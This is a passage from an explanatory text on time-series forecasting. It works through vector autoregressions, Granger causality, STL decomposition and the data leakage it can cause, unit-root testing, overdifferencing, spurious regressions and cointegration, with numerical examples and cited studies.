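zₜ = 0.1xₜ₋₁ + 0.6zₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where uₜ and vₜ are the innovations. At the forecast origin, spending growth is 1 point above average and income growth is average, so the starting point is (1, 0). The forecasts for the next step are 0.5 for spending and 0.1 for income. Feeding these back into the equations, as in ARIMA, gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.27 for spending and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11 for income.

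| Horizon | Spending | Income | Spending if income had no effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest data) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The high spending raises the income forecast, which peaks at the second step. Higher income then raises the spending forecast, so spending growth returns to its average more slowly than it would without income's effect.

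Forecast errors spread in the same way. Suppose the innovations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The two-step error for spending is the second innovation in spending plus 0.5 times the first, plus 0.2 times the first innovation in income. Its variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29. The income error depends on the same two first-step innovations, so the two errors have a correlation of about 0.13 even though the innovations have none. This correlation matters when forecasting a combination of the series, such as the gap between income and spending growth.

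A VAR of income and spending forecasts both series, so it can use its own income forecasts to predict spending more than one period ahead. An ordinary regression of spending on last period's income would need those income forecasts from elsewhere. The main alternative to this step-by-step (iterated) method is a direct forecast, which uses a separate regression for each horizon. Direct forecasts avoid compounding the mistakes of a badly specified one-step model, but they usually have larger estimation errors. Comparing the two methods on macroeconomic series, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) found that iterated forecasts did better relative to direct ones as the horizon grew.

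### Stability

The forecasts in the example return to the average because the system is stable. Its coefficient matrix has two eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.4, each of which is the factor by which a particular pattern shrinks at every step. If both series are 1 point above average, the next forecasts are both 0.7. If spending is 2 points above and income 1 point below, the next forecasts are 0.8 and −0.4, which is 40% of the starting values. The starting point (1, 0) is one third of the sum of these two patterns, so the forecasts at horizon h are

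spending: (0.7ʰ + 2 × 0.4ʰ)/3

income: (0.7ʰ − 0.4ʰ)/3

The second pattern fades quickly, after which the two forecasts are nearly equal and shrink by 30% a step.

A VAR(1) is stable if every eigenvalue of its coefficient matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value. For p lags, all roots of det(I − A₁s − … − Aₚsᵖ) = 0 must lie outside the unit circle, where I is the identity matrix. This extends the condition for a single autoregression.

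A vector autoregression can be unstable even when every coefficient is below 1. The same textbook chapter simulates two series in which each has a weight of 0.7 on its own last value and 0.2 on the other's. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so the system is stable. Raising the 0.2 to 0.4 would make them 1.1 and 0.3, and forecasts would generally grow without limit. With 0.3, the larger eigenvalue would be 1. Each series would then wander like a random walk, but the difference between them would be stationary, an example of cointegration.

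### Granger causality

In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) defined one series as causing another if past values of the first reduce the error variance of the best forecast of the second, given all other available information. In practice, forecasters can use only a chosen set of series, so the result depends on which series they include.

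A VAR makes this easy to test. Income does not Granger-cause spending if every coefficient on past income in the spending equation is zero. In the example above, the coefficients 0.2 and 0.1 mean that each series Granger-causes the other. *Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001) reports these tests for US inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, the main policy interest rate, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2000. Past unemployment helped predict inflation (p = 0.02), but past interest rates did not (p = 0.27). Past interest rates helped predict unemployment, and past inflation and unemployment both helped predict interest rates.

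A significant Granger-causality test doesn't necessarily mean a much better forecast. In the textbook chapter's monthly data for 1976 to 1996, the gap between US and Canadian interest rates Granger-causes changes in the exchange rate (p = 0.014), but a one-lag VAR explains less than 4% of the variance of those changes. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, and considered forecasts of data outside the estimation sample the best evidence.

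Granger causality also does not show what would happen if somebody changed one of the series. A third series may drive both and affect one sooner, so that one helps to predict the other without causing it. *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions* (Christiano, 2012) describes how Sims found in 1972 that the money supply helped to predict US output but not the reverse, and took this as support for the view that money drives business cycles. When he later added an interest rate to the VAR, money no longer helped to predict output, and he withdrew the conclusion.

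People also act on what they expect. In early VARs, inflation tended to rise after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Stock and Watson report Sims's explanation that the Federal Reserve had raised rates because it expected inflation, based on information missing from the models. A central bank that mistook this pattern for cause and effect would cut rates to fight inflation.

A Granger causality test can also miss a real effect. Christiano cites a theoretical model by the economist Thomas Sargent in which money affects inflation but does not Granger-cause it, because of how the central bank sets policy. Under a different policy, the test would give a different result.

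The usual test also covers only the point forecast. Chen and Wang point out that a series may help predict the rest of the distribution, including the width of a forecast interval, even if it does not improve the forecast of the mean.

### Impulse responses

An impulse response traces the effect of a single shock on every series over time. The table for spending and income shows one, assuming the 1-point rise in spending comes with no shock to income. In real data, the two shocks usually occur together. If the innovations have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, a 1-point shock to spending comes with an average shock of 0.5 to income. The next forecasts are then 0.6 for spending and 0.4 for income, four times the 0.1 in the table.

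The data don't show which series moved first within the period, so economists have to make an assumption. A common method, which Sims used, puts the series in order and lets each shock affect only its own series and later ones within the period. Three series have six possible orders, which can give different responses.

Other methods use economic theory, and their results can be just as sensitive to the assumptions. Stock and Watson estimated the effect of a surprise 1-point rise in interest rates under two assumptions about Federal Reserve policy. If the Federal Reserve reacts to past inflation and unemployment, the rate rise adds about 0.2 points to unemployment, mostly in the third year. If it reacts to forecasts of them, unemployment rises by 0.5 points within a year. Ordinary forecasts from the VAR don't depend on this choice, because they use only the estimated coefficients and the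 covariances of the innovations.

### When does a second series help?

When the coefficients are known, adding a second series can never make the best linear forecast of the first worse. Riise and Tjøstheim (1984), in *Theory and practice of multivariate ARMA forecasting*, point out that it may not improve the forecast. It helps only if the second series contains information about the first's future that the first's own past does not.

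In the spending and income example, the VAR forecasts only slightly better than a separate model for each series. Spending on its own follows an ARIMA(2,0,1), and its past already reflects much of the earlier effect of income. If the innovations are uncorrelated with variances of 1, the best one-step forecast of spending from its own past has an error variance of 1.06, compared with 1 for the VAR. The VAR's typical error is therefore about 3% smaller for spending and less than 1% smaller for income. The gain is much larger if income is more volatile. If income's innovations had a standard deviation of 5, the error variance for spending would be 2.2 without income data and still 1 with them.

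Forecasters have to estimate the coefficients, and each extra series adds coefficients to every equation, so estimation error can easily wipe out a small theoretical gain from adding a series. Single-series models are also strong competitors in macroeconomics. *MACROCAST* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for economic data, credits Box and Jenkins with showing that simple single-series models capture much of the predictable variation in individual economic series.

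In an early test of a small VAR, Stock and Watson forecast the same three US series from 1985 to 2000, re-estimating the models each quarter on the data up to that point. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Series | Quarters ahead | Random walk | Autoregression | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Inflation | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
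| Unemployment | 2 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Interest rate | 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 2.18 | 1.92 | 1.70 |

For interest rates, which the Federal Reserve sets partly in response to inflation and unemployment, the VAR's errors were 11% to 12% lower than the autoregression's. For unemployment, the VAR did no better two quarters ahead, but its errors were 18% lower eight quarters ahead. For inflation, it was barely more accurate, even though unemployment had passed the Granger test.

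This evidence is limited because sixteen years contain only eight separate two-year periods, and the forecasts used revised figures that were not available at the time. Stock and Watson also warn that the coefficients of VARs with two or three series often change over time, which can make the models' forecasts poor.

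## How does STL separate trend from season, and how is it used to forecast?

ARIMA and vector autoregressions start from an equation for how the next value arises. STL starts from the finished record and splits every value into a trend T, a seasonal part S and a remainder R:

yₜ = Tₜ + Sₜ + Rₜ

Robert Cleveland, William Cleveland, Jean McRae and Irma Terpenning published STL in 1990. One of their examples, which is still the usual illustration, is the monthly concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, from January 1959 to December 1987. The concentration rises from about 315 to about 350 parts per million (ppm) over that period. Within each year, it peaks in late spring and is lowest in early autumn, because northern plants take up CO₂ as they grow and release it as they decay.

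### Loess

STL relies on loess, or locally weighted regression. A simple moving average replaces each value with the mean of its neighbours, whereas loess fits a short line through the neighbours and gives nearer ones more weight. In the procedure Cleveland and Devlin (1988) describe in *Locally Weighted Regression*, loess smooths the series at a given date using the q nearest observations. Each observation gets a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from the date and D is the distance to the farthest of the q observations. Loess then fits a line or a quadratic curve by weighted least squares and uses its height at that date as the smoothed value. It repeats this for every date.

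STL fits either constants or straight lines. With straight lines and a window of seven equally spaced observations, each smoothed value is a weighted sum with these weights:

| Distance in steps | Middle of the series (each side) | Last date in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | outside the window | −0.10 |
| 5 | outside the window | −0.04 |
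| 6 | outside the window | 0 |

At the last date, the window contains no later values, so the latest value gets more than twice the weight it would get in the middle of the series. Some weights are negative because the fitted line can tilt, so a high value five steps back raises the left end of the line and lowers the right end.

### The inner loop

STL has to estimate the trend and the seasonal part together, since each is easier to see once the other is gone. It alternates between them in an inner loop of six steps:

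1. Subtract the current trend from the data. The first trend is zero, so the first pass uses the raw data.
2. Split the result into one subseries per season (all the Januaries, all the Februaries and so on) and smooth each across the years with loess. Extend each smooth by one year at both ends, because the next step shortens the series.
3. Put the smoothed subseries back in date order and extract whatever is not seasonal. This takes two moving averages over a full period, a third over three values, and a loess smooth.
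4. Subtract the output of step 3 from the recombined series. The difference is the new seasonal part.
5. Subtract the seasonal part from the original data to get the seasonally adjusted series.
6. Smooth the adjusted series with loess to get the new trend.

Suppose a quarterly series has the values 196, 184, 178 and 198 in one year and 204, 192, 186 and 206 in the next, with every quarter rising by 8 a year throughout. Each quarter's subseries is already a straight line, so smoothing it with local lines changes nothing. Averaging over four quarters cancels the seasonal pattern and leaves a line that rises by 2 a quarter (186, 188, 190, 192 and so on). Subtracting that line leaves seasonal parts of +10, −4, −12 and +6. Without step 3, the seasonal part would contain the whole level of the series.

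One pass is enough here because the trend is a straight line. Real trends bend, so the software repeats the loop. According to the R Project's manual page for the version in the statistical language R, *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*, two passes are usually enough. The page also describes the filter in step 3 as applying to each subseries separately, but *bugs in documentation of stats::stl* (van der Loo, 2017) identifies this as a mistake. The 1990 paper filters the recombined series. Filtering the January values alone would not compare January with the rest of the year.

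The lecture notes *Seasonal-Trend Decomposition using LOESS (STL)* apply STL to the CO₂ series. In 1959, the seasonal component falls from +2.84 ppm in May to −2.87 ppm in October. The remainder over the whole record has a standard deviation of about 0.2 ppm, so trend and season account for nearly all the variation.

### The outer loop

A single wild value can distort both the trend and its own month's seasonal pattern. STL's optional outer loop, usually called robust fitting, reduces the damage. After the inner loop finishes, the software finds the median absolute remainder, M, and gives each observation a robustness weight of

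(1 − (R/6M)²)²

or zero if its remainder exceeds 6M in size. The inner loop then runs again, with the loess weights for the seasonal and trend smoothing multiplied by these. If M were 0.15 ppm for the CO₂ series, a month 0.45 ppm off would keep a weight of 0.56, and a month more than 0.9 ppm off would drop out. The outlier still appears in full in the remainder.

The notes in the original program, which Debian distributes with the Python library statsmodels, advise against robust fitting for data without outliers. For data with outliers, they call three rounds "very secure" and suggest five or ten in extreme cases. In the R manual's example, monthly deaths from lung disease among British men, robust fitting gives almost no weight to ten of the 72 months. In statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, robust and ordinary fits to the European Union's production of electrical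 equipment differ noticeably only around the 2008 financial crisis.

### Choosing the windows

The user has to supply the seasonal period m and a window for each smoother. The trend window is measured in observations, but the seasonal window is measured in cycles because its smoother runs across the same season in successive cycles, such as every January in monthly data. Guides sometimes confuse the two, for instance by setting the trend window at one and a half times the seasonal window. The software's default trend window is the smallest odd number that is at least 1.5m/(1 − 1.5/s), where s is the seasonal window. For monthly data, that gives 23 months when s is 7 and 21 months when s is 13.

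A seasonal window that is too short lets noise into the seasonal part, while one that is too long misses real changes in the pattern. The original program's notes recommend at least seven cycles, and the automated version in the textbook page *STL decomposition* uses 13. R also has a "periodic" setting, which in effect replaces the smoothing of each month's values with their average over all years, so the seasonal pattern is the same every year.

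For the CO₂ series, the choice of window makes only a small difference. In the lecture notes, the seasonal curves for windows of 7, 13 and 25 years almost coincide. statsmodels' *Setting the seasonal value in STL* uses a longer record, up to December 2024, and plots each month separately. With a window of 7, a month's seasonal value jumps from year to year, while with 41 it changes smoothly. The trend is practically the same in both. The seasonal curves in the lecture notes still look alike because these jumps are small next to a yearly swing of nearly 6 ppm. In a series with more noise and a weaker season, the jumps could be as large as the seasonal pattern itself.

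A trend window that is too short lets noise and leftover seasonality into the trend, while one that is too long smooths over turning points and leaves them in the remainder. In *Seasonal Decomposition for Geographical Time Series using Nonparametric Regression*, Gweon (2013) decomposed 468 months of CO₂ data with a trend window of about 100 months. The remainder contained nine slow swings, roughly one every four years, that were too quick for the trend and too irregular for the seasonal part. Gweon captured them with an additional loess component. Treating the remainder as white noise in a forecast would have discarded usable information.

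### What STL requires of the data

STL assumes that the seasonal period is known, that the components add up to the data, and that the trend and seasonal pattern change slowly compared with the smoothing windows. It spreads a sudden jump in level over neighbouring dates. The series does not need to be stationary. In the CO₂ record, for example, the trend rises throughout, and Gweon found that the seasonal swing also grows slightly.

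When the seasonal swing grows in proportion to the level, taking logarithms first makes the parts additive. A December 20% above trend is 20 units high when the trend is 100 and 40 units high when it is 200, but in logarithms the gap is 0.18 both times. An earlier edition of the same textbook page, *STL decomposition*, suggests a Box–Cox transformation, a family that includes the logarithm, for cases between additive and proportional. It also notes that STL does not automatically adjust for calendar effects such as the number of trading days in a month. R's standard version stops if any value is missing, but the add-on package *stlplus* accepts missing values.

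### From decomposition to forecast

STL describes the observed data but gives no probability model for how the series continues, so by itself it produces neither a forecast nor a prediction interval. Hafen, in *Local regression models*, describes its trend and seasonal components as deterministic, meaning fixed curves with no random behaviour.

Forecasters get around this by splitting the job. They forecast the seasonally adjusted series, which contains the trend and the remainder, with a non-seasonal ARIMA or exponential smoothing model. They forecast the seasonal part by repeating its last full cycle, which is the seasonal naive method applied to one component. Then they add the two. The quarterly series above ends with an adjusted level of 200. If the model extends its rise of 2 a quarter, the forecasts are:

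| Quarter ahead | Adjusted series | Seasonal part | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | +10 | 212 |
| 2 | 204 | −4 | 200 |
| 3 | 206 | −12 | 194 |
| 4 | 208 | +6 | 214 |

If the forecaster took logarithms before decomposing, the last step is to exponentiate the sum.

statsmodels does this for 257 months of the electrical equipment series, using an ARIMA(1,1,0) with a steady drift for the adjusted data. The estimated autoregressive coefficient is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.05, so the adjusted series behaves much like a random walk. The forecast is therefore little more than the latest adjusted value, a drift of about 0.12 a month, and last year's seasonal pattern.

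The forecast intervals need more caution than the point forecasts. An interval from the ARIMA model accounts only for uncertainty in the seasonally adjusted series and treats the seasonal part as known. In the statsmodels example, the residuals also have much heavier tails than a normal distribution and their variance changes over time, so the usual interval formula does not fit them well.

A short seasonal window makes the problem worse. If the irregular movements are white noise, a seven-year window moves about 30% of their variance into the seasonal component in the middle of a monthly record. The adjusted series then looks less noisy than the data are, and a model fitted to it tends to underestimate its forecast errors. One way to check is to run the entire procedure from a series of past dates and measure those errors directly.

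### Estimates at the end of the series change

A forecast depends most on the latest trend and seasonal values, which STL estimates least precisely. If the noise is independent, the weights in the loess table imply that the error variance of a seven-point smooth is 2.5 times as large at the last date as in the middle of the series.

Suppose that sales last December were 10 units above their usual December level purely by chance. With a seven-year seasonal window, this raises the smoothed value for that December by 6.3 units, and most of the increase carries over into the forecast for next December. Once three more Decembers of data are available, the same observation is in the middle of its window and raises its own smoothed value by only 2.9 units. The estimate for that December has changed even though the recorded sales figure has not.

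A longer window reduces these revisions. With ten years of data and a periodic pattern, the freak December would raise the December average by only 1 unit. But a longer window also makes the seasonal pattern slower to adjust if December sales really have moved to a higher level. Statistical agencies also have to revise their seasonal adjustments. The X-11-ARIMA method reduces these revisions by extending the series with ARIMA forecasts before smoothing, so that the last observations have values on both sides.

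### Decomposing before the split leaks the future

To test a forecasting method, forecasters hold back the last part of the record and see how well the method predicts it. If they decompose the whole record first, the held-back values influence the trend and seasonal parts that the model uses. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists this as a form of data leakage, the accidental use of information that would not be available when the forecast is made.

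Leakage from the test period can make a forecast look much more accurate than it is. Suppose monthly data are white noise with a variance of 1, so the best possible forecast is the mean, with an error variance of 1. A forecaster uses the final year as the test period, but smooths each month's subseries over the full record with a seven-year loess window and takes the smoothed values for the final year as forecasts. Each test value then has a weight of 0.63 in its own forecast, and the apparent error variance is 0.33, a third of the mean's. If the forecaster instead stops the smoothing at the forecast origin and carries the last smoothed values forward, the error variance is 1.59, which is higher than the mean's.

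*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) reports that its own tests on a yearly series confirmed the leakage. It also notes that adding one year of data can change every earlier value of the components. When the next year arrives, a model trained on the earlier components therefore receives inputs that no longer match its training data, and good test results may not carry over to real forecasts.

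The remedy is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only data up to that date. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), on forecasting electricity demand, calls this walk-forward decomposition and says that most studies combining decomposition with forecasting do not decompose the data properly. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that this procedure keeps the test value out of its own forecast, provided the scaling, model settings and choice of inputs also come from the training data. Both use wavelets, which split a series into fast and slow oscillations, but the argument applies to STL too because its smoothing windows also reach forward in time.

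### MSTL, RobustSTL and STR

STL extracts a single seasonal pattern, but hourly electricity demand has at least two, one daily and one weekly. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) extends the method to such data. It uses STL to estimate and remove one seasonal pattern at a time, then refines each estimate with the other patterns removed. On simulated data and altered real data, its results were competitive with those of STR and two forecasting tools that handle several seasonal patterns, TBATS and Prophet, and it required less computation. Its smoothing windows are still two-sided, so the problems of revision and leakage remain.

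RobustSTL handles sudden changes, which loess blurs. It estimates the trend by minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones, with a penalty that allows a few abrupt shifts. To estimate the seasonal part, it compares each value with similar values near the same point in earlier cycles, so a daily peak that arrives an hour late can still count as part of the seasonal pattern.

STL has no probability model. STR (seasonal-trend decomposition using regression) provides one by estimating all the components in a single regression, with penalties that keep them smooth. This gives confidence intervals for the trend and seasonal parts. The regression can also include outside variables such as holidays or trading days, which STL users have to adjust for separately.

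All three still require the user to specify the seasonal periods. *LGTD* (2026) proposes a decomposition that does not need a preset seasonal period, for series whose cycle is unknown or changes over time.

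## When does differencing make a series safe to model?

ARIMA and vector autoregression rely on stationarity, which forecasters usually try to achieve by differencing. Differencing works when the series has a unit root. A series that varies around a fixed trend doesn't need it, and it cannot correct a changing variance or changing coefficients. With several series, differencing can also discard useful information about how far apart they are.

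### Kinds of non-stationarity

Suppose two monthly series both rise by about 2 units a month. One is a fixed line plus white noise, yₜ = 100 + 2t + εₜ. The other is a random walk with drift, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 2 + εₜ. Over a few years they can look alike, but a shock of 5 raises the fixed-trend series for one month and the random walk permanently.

Detrending, or subtracting a fitted line, reduces the fixed-trend series to white noise but does not make the random walk stationary, because the walk wanders away from any line. Differencing makes both series stationary. The random walk becomes 2 + εₜ, and the fixed-trend series becomes 2 + εₜ − εₜ₋₁, where the differencing itself has introduced a correlation between neighbouring values.

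Seasonal patterns can also be fixed or change over time. If December sales are always 20 units above average, subtracting each month's average is enough. If each December's sales equal the previous December's plus a new shock, the series has a seasonal unit root and needs a seasonal difference, yₜ − yₜ₋₁₂. A year-on-year change is the sum of twelve monthly changes, so seasonal differencing also removes an ordinary unit root. OTexts therefore recommends taking the seasonal difference first and checking whether the series still needs another difference. *Introduction to ARIMA models* (Nau, 2014) sets a limit of one seasonal difference and two differences in total.

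Logarithms and other Box–Cox transforms even out a variance that depends on the level of the series. The Box–Cox formula is (yᵏ − 1)/k, which becomes the logarithm as k approaches 0. If the standard deviation rises from 10 to 40 as the level rises from 100 to 400, taking logarithms makes the variation roughly equal at both levels. If it rises only from 10 to 20, a square root (k = 0.5) has the same effect. The transform has to come before differencing, because differencing can produce negative values, which have no logarithm.

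| Source of non-stationarity | Subtracting a line or seasonal averages | Differencing | Log or Box–Cox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend or seasonal pattern | Removes it | Removes it, but adds false autocorrelation | No |
| Unit root | No | Removes it | No |
| Seasonal unit root | No | Removes it, if the difference is seasonal | No |
| Variance that depends on the level | No | No | Removes it |
| Variance that changes for other reasons | No | No | No |
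| Changing coefficients | No | No | No |

Share prices have calm and turbulent periods at the same price level, so their variance needs its own model. If an autoregressive coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.3 halfway through the record, no transform in the table will make one coefficient fit the whole series.

### Why a coefficient of 0.95 is not close enough to 1

Suppose the latest value of a series is 10 above its historical mean and the innovations have a standard deviation of 2. A random walk gives a forecast 10 above the mean at every horizon. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.95 gives a forecast 9.5 above the mean one step ahead, 5.4 above it at twelve steps and 0.5 above it at sixty. At twelve steps, the 95% interval is ±10.6 for the AR(1) and ±13.6 for the random walk. At sixty steps, it is ±12.5 for the AR(1) and ±30.4 for the random walk.

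The Dickey–Fuller test helps forecasters choose between the two models. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides of an AR(1) gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = c + (φ₁ − 1)yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The coefficient φ₁ − 1 is zero if the series has a unit root, so the current level does not help to predict the next change. It is negative if the series returns to a mean, so high values tend to come before falls. The test estimates this coefficient by least squares, divides the estimate by its standard error, and rejects the null hypothesis of a unit root if the result is sufficiently negative. The augmented version adds past changes to the equation to account for other autocorrelation. The documentation of the NAG numerical software library describes versions with no constant, with a constant, and with a constant and a trend.

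The Dickey–Fuller statistic does not follow the usual bell curve. With a constant in the equation, it must fall below about −2.86 to reject a unit root at the 5% level, compared with −1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. The threshold is lower because any finite record lies partly above and partly below its own average, so even a random walk appears to return to it. Over 100 steps of a true random walk, the estimate of φ₁ averages about 0.95, although the true value is 1.

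The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary. It subtracts the mean (or a fitted trend) and keeps a running total of the deviations. This total stays small in a stationary series, where positive and negative deviations soon offset each other, but becomes large in a random walk, which spends long stretches on one side of the mean. The test statistic is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by T² and by an estimate of the variance that allows for short-run autocorrelation. Values above about 0.46 reject stationarity around a mean at the 5% level. In OTexts' example, the statistic is 3.56 for Google's 2015 share price and 0.099 for its daily changes, so one difference is enough.

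### What short samples can and cannot show

When the true coefficient is 0.95, estimates from 100 observations average about 0.91. For a random walk, the average is only about 0.04 higher. Individual estimates vary by roughly that much, so the estimates from the two cases overlap heavily.

In *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996) measured how often unit root tests detect stationarity, using 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations in each setting. They adjusted the tests to reject a true unit root 5% of the time. They also proposed DF-GLS, a stronger version of the Dickey-Fuller test, which estimates the series mean by assuming that the autoregressive coefficient is close to 1 and then tests the deviations from that mean.

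| True coefficient | Dickey–Fuller | DF-GLS, series starting at its mean | DF-GLS, series starting at a typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 22% | 60% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 93% | 68% |

When the largest autoregressive root is 0.95, the standard unit-root test fails to detect stationarity nine times out of ten. DF-GLS detects it more often, but much of its advantage depends on the series starting near its mean. Real series are also hard to classify. *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series* finds wide intervals for this root in many of the annual US series that economists often use to study unit roots.

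The Dickey–Fuller test can also reject a unit root that is present. Elliott and colleagues simulated an ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ₁ = −0.8, the model for which simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 is optimal. It has a unit root, but each shock mostly cancels at the next step, so the series looks stationary. With standard large-sample critical values, a nominal 5% test rejected the unit root 46% of the time.

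Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, suggest using the KPSS test alongside a standard unit-root test, and their simulations indicate that this may reduce wrong conclusions. Because the two tests have opposite null hypotheses, they agree when one rejects and the other doesn't. If neither rejects, the record is probably too short to settle the question. Agreement isn't proof, however, because a stationary series with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.95 also strays from its mean for long periods, which can lead the KPSS test to reject stationarity.

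### The cost of differencing too much

White noise is the simplest example of what an unnecessary difference does. If yₜ = εₜ, with variance σ², the differenced series is εₜ − εₜ₋₁, which has variance 2σ² because it contains two independent shocks. Each shock appears with a plus sign and then, one step later, with a minus sign, so neighbouring values have a covariance of −σ² and a correlation of −0.5. Differencing again raises the variance to 6σ² and makes the correlation −0.67.

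A forecaster who treats these changes as white noise will use the latest value as the forecast. The error variance is then 2σ² at every horizon, twice what it would be if they forecast the mean. The prediction intervals are worse, because the random-walk formula gives an error variance of 24σ² at twelve steps, which makes the interval about three and a half times as wide as it should be given the actual variance of 2σ².

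Autoregressive terms recover part of the lost accuracy. Using one lag of the changes reduces the one-step error variance to 1.5σ², and using two reduces it to 1.33σ². A moving-average term with θ₁ = −1 would cancel the difference, but the model would not be invertible, and automatic software generally rejects such models. Nau lists a strong negative autocorrelation and a moving-average coefficient near this value as signs of overdifferencing, and advises against differencing a series whose lag-1 autocorrelation is already zero or negative.

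Differencing too little can increase forecast error far more than differencing too much. If a forecaster treats a random walk as white noise and predicts the average of its last 100 observations, the one-step error variance is about 34σ², compared with σ² for the naive forecast. An autoregression fitted to the undifferenced data would do much better, since its estimated coefficient would be close to 1. *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) cites earlier advice that imposing too many unit roots does less harm to long-horizon forecasts than imposing too few.

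### Regressions between unrelated random walks

Unit roots can also make two unrelated series appear related. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one series in each pair on the other. The relationship was significant in a standard 5% test for about three quarters of the pairs, when only about five pairs should have passed. The average t-statistic was 4.5 in absolute value, compared with an expected 0.8, and Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for significance should have been about 11.2 instead of 2.

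They then regressed one series on up to five others, all independent of it, and ran 100 simulations of each case. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which a test at the 5% level found a relationship.

| Number of explanatory series | Random walks | Their changes | ARIMA(0,1,1) series | Their changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 8% | 64% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 4% | 81% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | 82% | 7% |
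| 4 | 95% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% | 90% | 13% |

Regressions on five irrelevant random walks explained 59% of the variance on average. Differencing the random walks brought false positives down to the expected rate. Differencing the ARIMA(0,1,1) series still left about twice the expected rate, because the changes in those series are autocorrelated.

The usual standard error assumes that the regression's errors are independent. If the two walks are unrelated, the errors are a random walk, so 50 neighbouring values contain far less information than 50 independent ones. More data does not help, because the t-statistics grow without limit as the sample gets longer, as the econometrician Peter Phillips proved in 1986 (Giles, 2015, *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*). They grow roughly with the square root of the sample length, so a sample four times as long would about double them.

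Strong correlation between neighbouring residuals is a warning sign. The Durbin–Watson statistic is near 2 when neighbouring residuals are uncorrelated and near 0 when they are almost equal, and it averaged 0.32 in the regressions of one random walk on another. Granger and Newbold also cite a regression of UK consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on income) for 1947 to 1962. In levels, it had an adjusted R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.59, but the adjusted R² fell to −0.03 when the regression was run in changes.

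Granger and Newbold recommended differencing every series that appears highly autocorrelated, though not as a universal cure. Hendry disagreed. In a panel discussion published by Ericsson and Martinez (2026) in *Unit Roots and Cointegration*, he recalls arguing at a 1975 conference organised by Sims that adding lags to the regression would also avoid the problem and keep the information in the levels. Granger replied that it was invalid to explain changes with levels. His attempt to prove this led him to the concept of cointegration.

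### Cointegration and error correction

In *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, Engle and Granger (1987) defined series with unit roots as cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary. They found cointegration between US consumption and income, and between short and long interest rates, but not between wages and prices.

Wheat prices in two towns are a simple example. If the gap between them is large, traders buy in the cheap town and sell in the expensive one. Let xₜ and zₜ be the prices, and suppose that each depends on its own last value with a weight of 0.7 and on the other's with a weight of 0.3. Subtracting the previous price from both sides of each equation gives

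xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = −0.3(xₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁) + uₜ

zₜ − zₜ₋₁ = 0.3(xₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁) + vₜ

This is the error-correction form of the VAR. If the prices are 110 and 100, the forecasts are 107 and 103 for the next month, 105.8 and 104.2 for the month after, and eventually 105 for both. The gap shrinks by 60% a month, while the average of the two prices is a random walk.

For N series and p lags, the general form is

Δyₜ = γβ′yₜ₋₁ + Γ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + Γₚ₋₁Δyₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + εₜ

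Here Δ means the change since the previous step. The columns of β are the weights that define the stationary combinations, γ determines how fast each series responds to them, and the Γ matrices are the short-run effects of past changes. In the wheat example, β is (1, −1), γ is (−0.3, 0.3), and there are no short-run terms.

Engle and Granger estimate the model in two steps. They first regress one series on the others in levels and treat the residual as the gap. Granger and Newbold warned about this kind of regression, and its standard errors are still misleading. But if the series are cointegrated, the coefficients converge on the true weights unusually fast, because every other combination of the series wanders. They then regress the changes on the previous period's gap and on past changes.

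Before the second step, the forecaster needs to test whether the gap is stationary. Least squares picks the combination with the smallest variance, which tends to look stationary even when it isn't, so this test needs stricter critical values than an ordinary Dickey–Fuller test. This test also has the same weakness in short samples. In Engle and Granger's simulations of a simple two-series system, the best of seven tests detected cointegration 66% of the time when 80% of the gap carried over to the next step, and only 20% of the time when 90% did.

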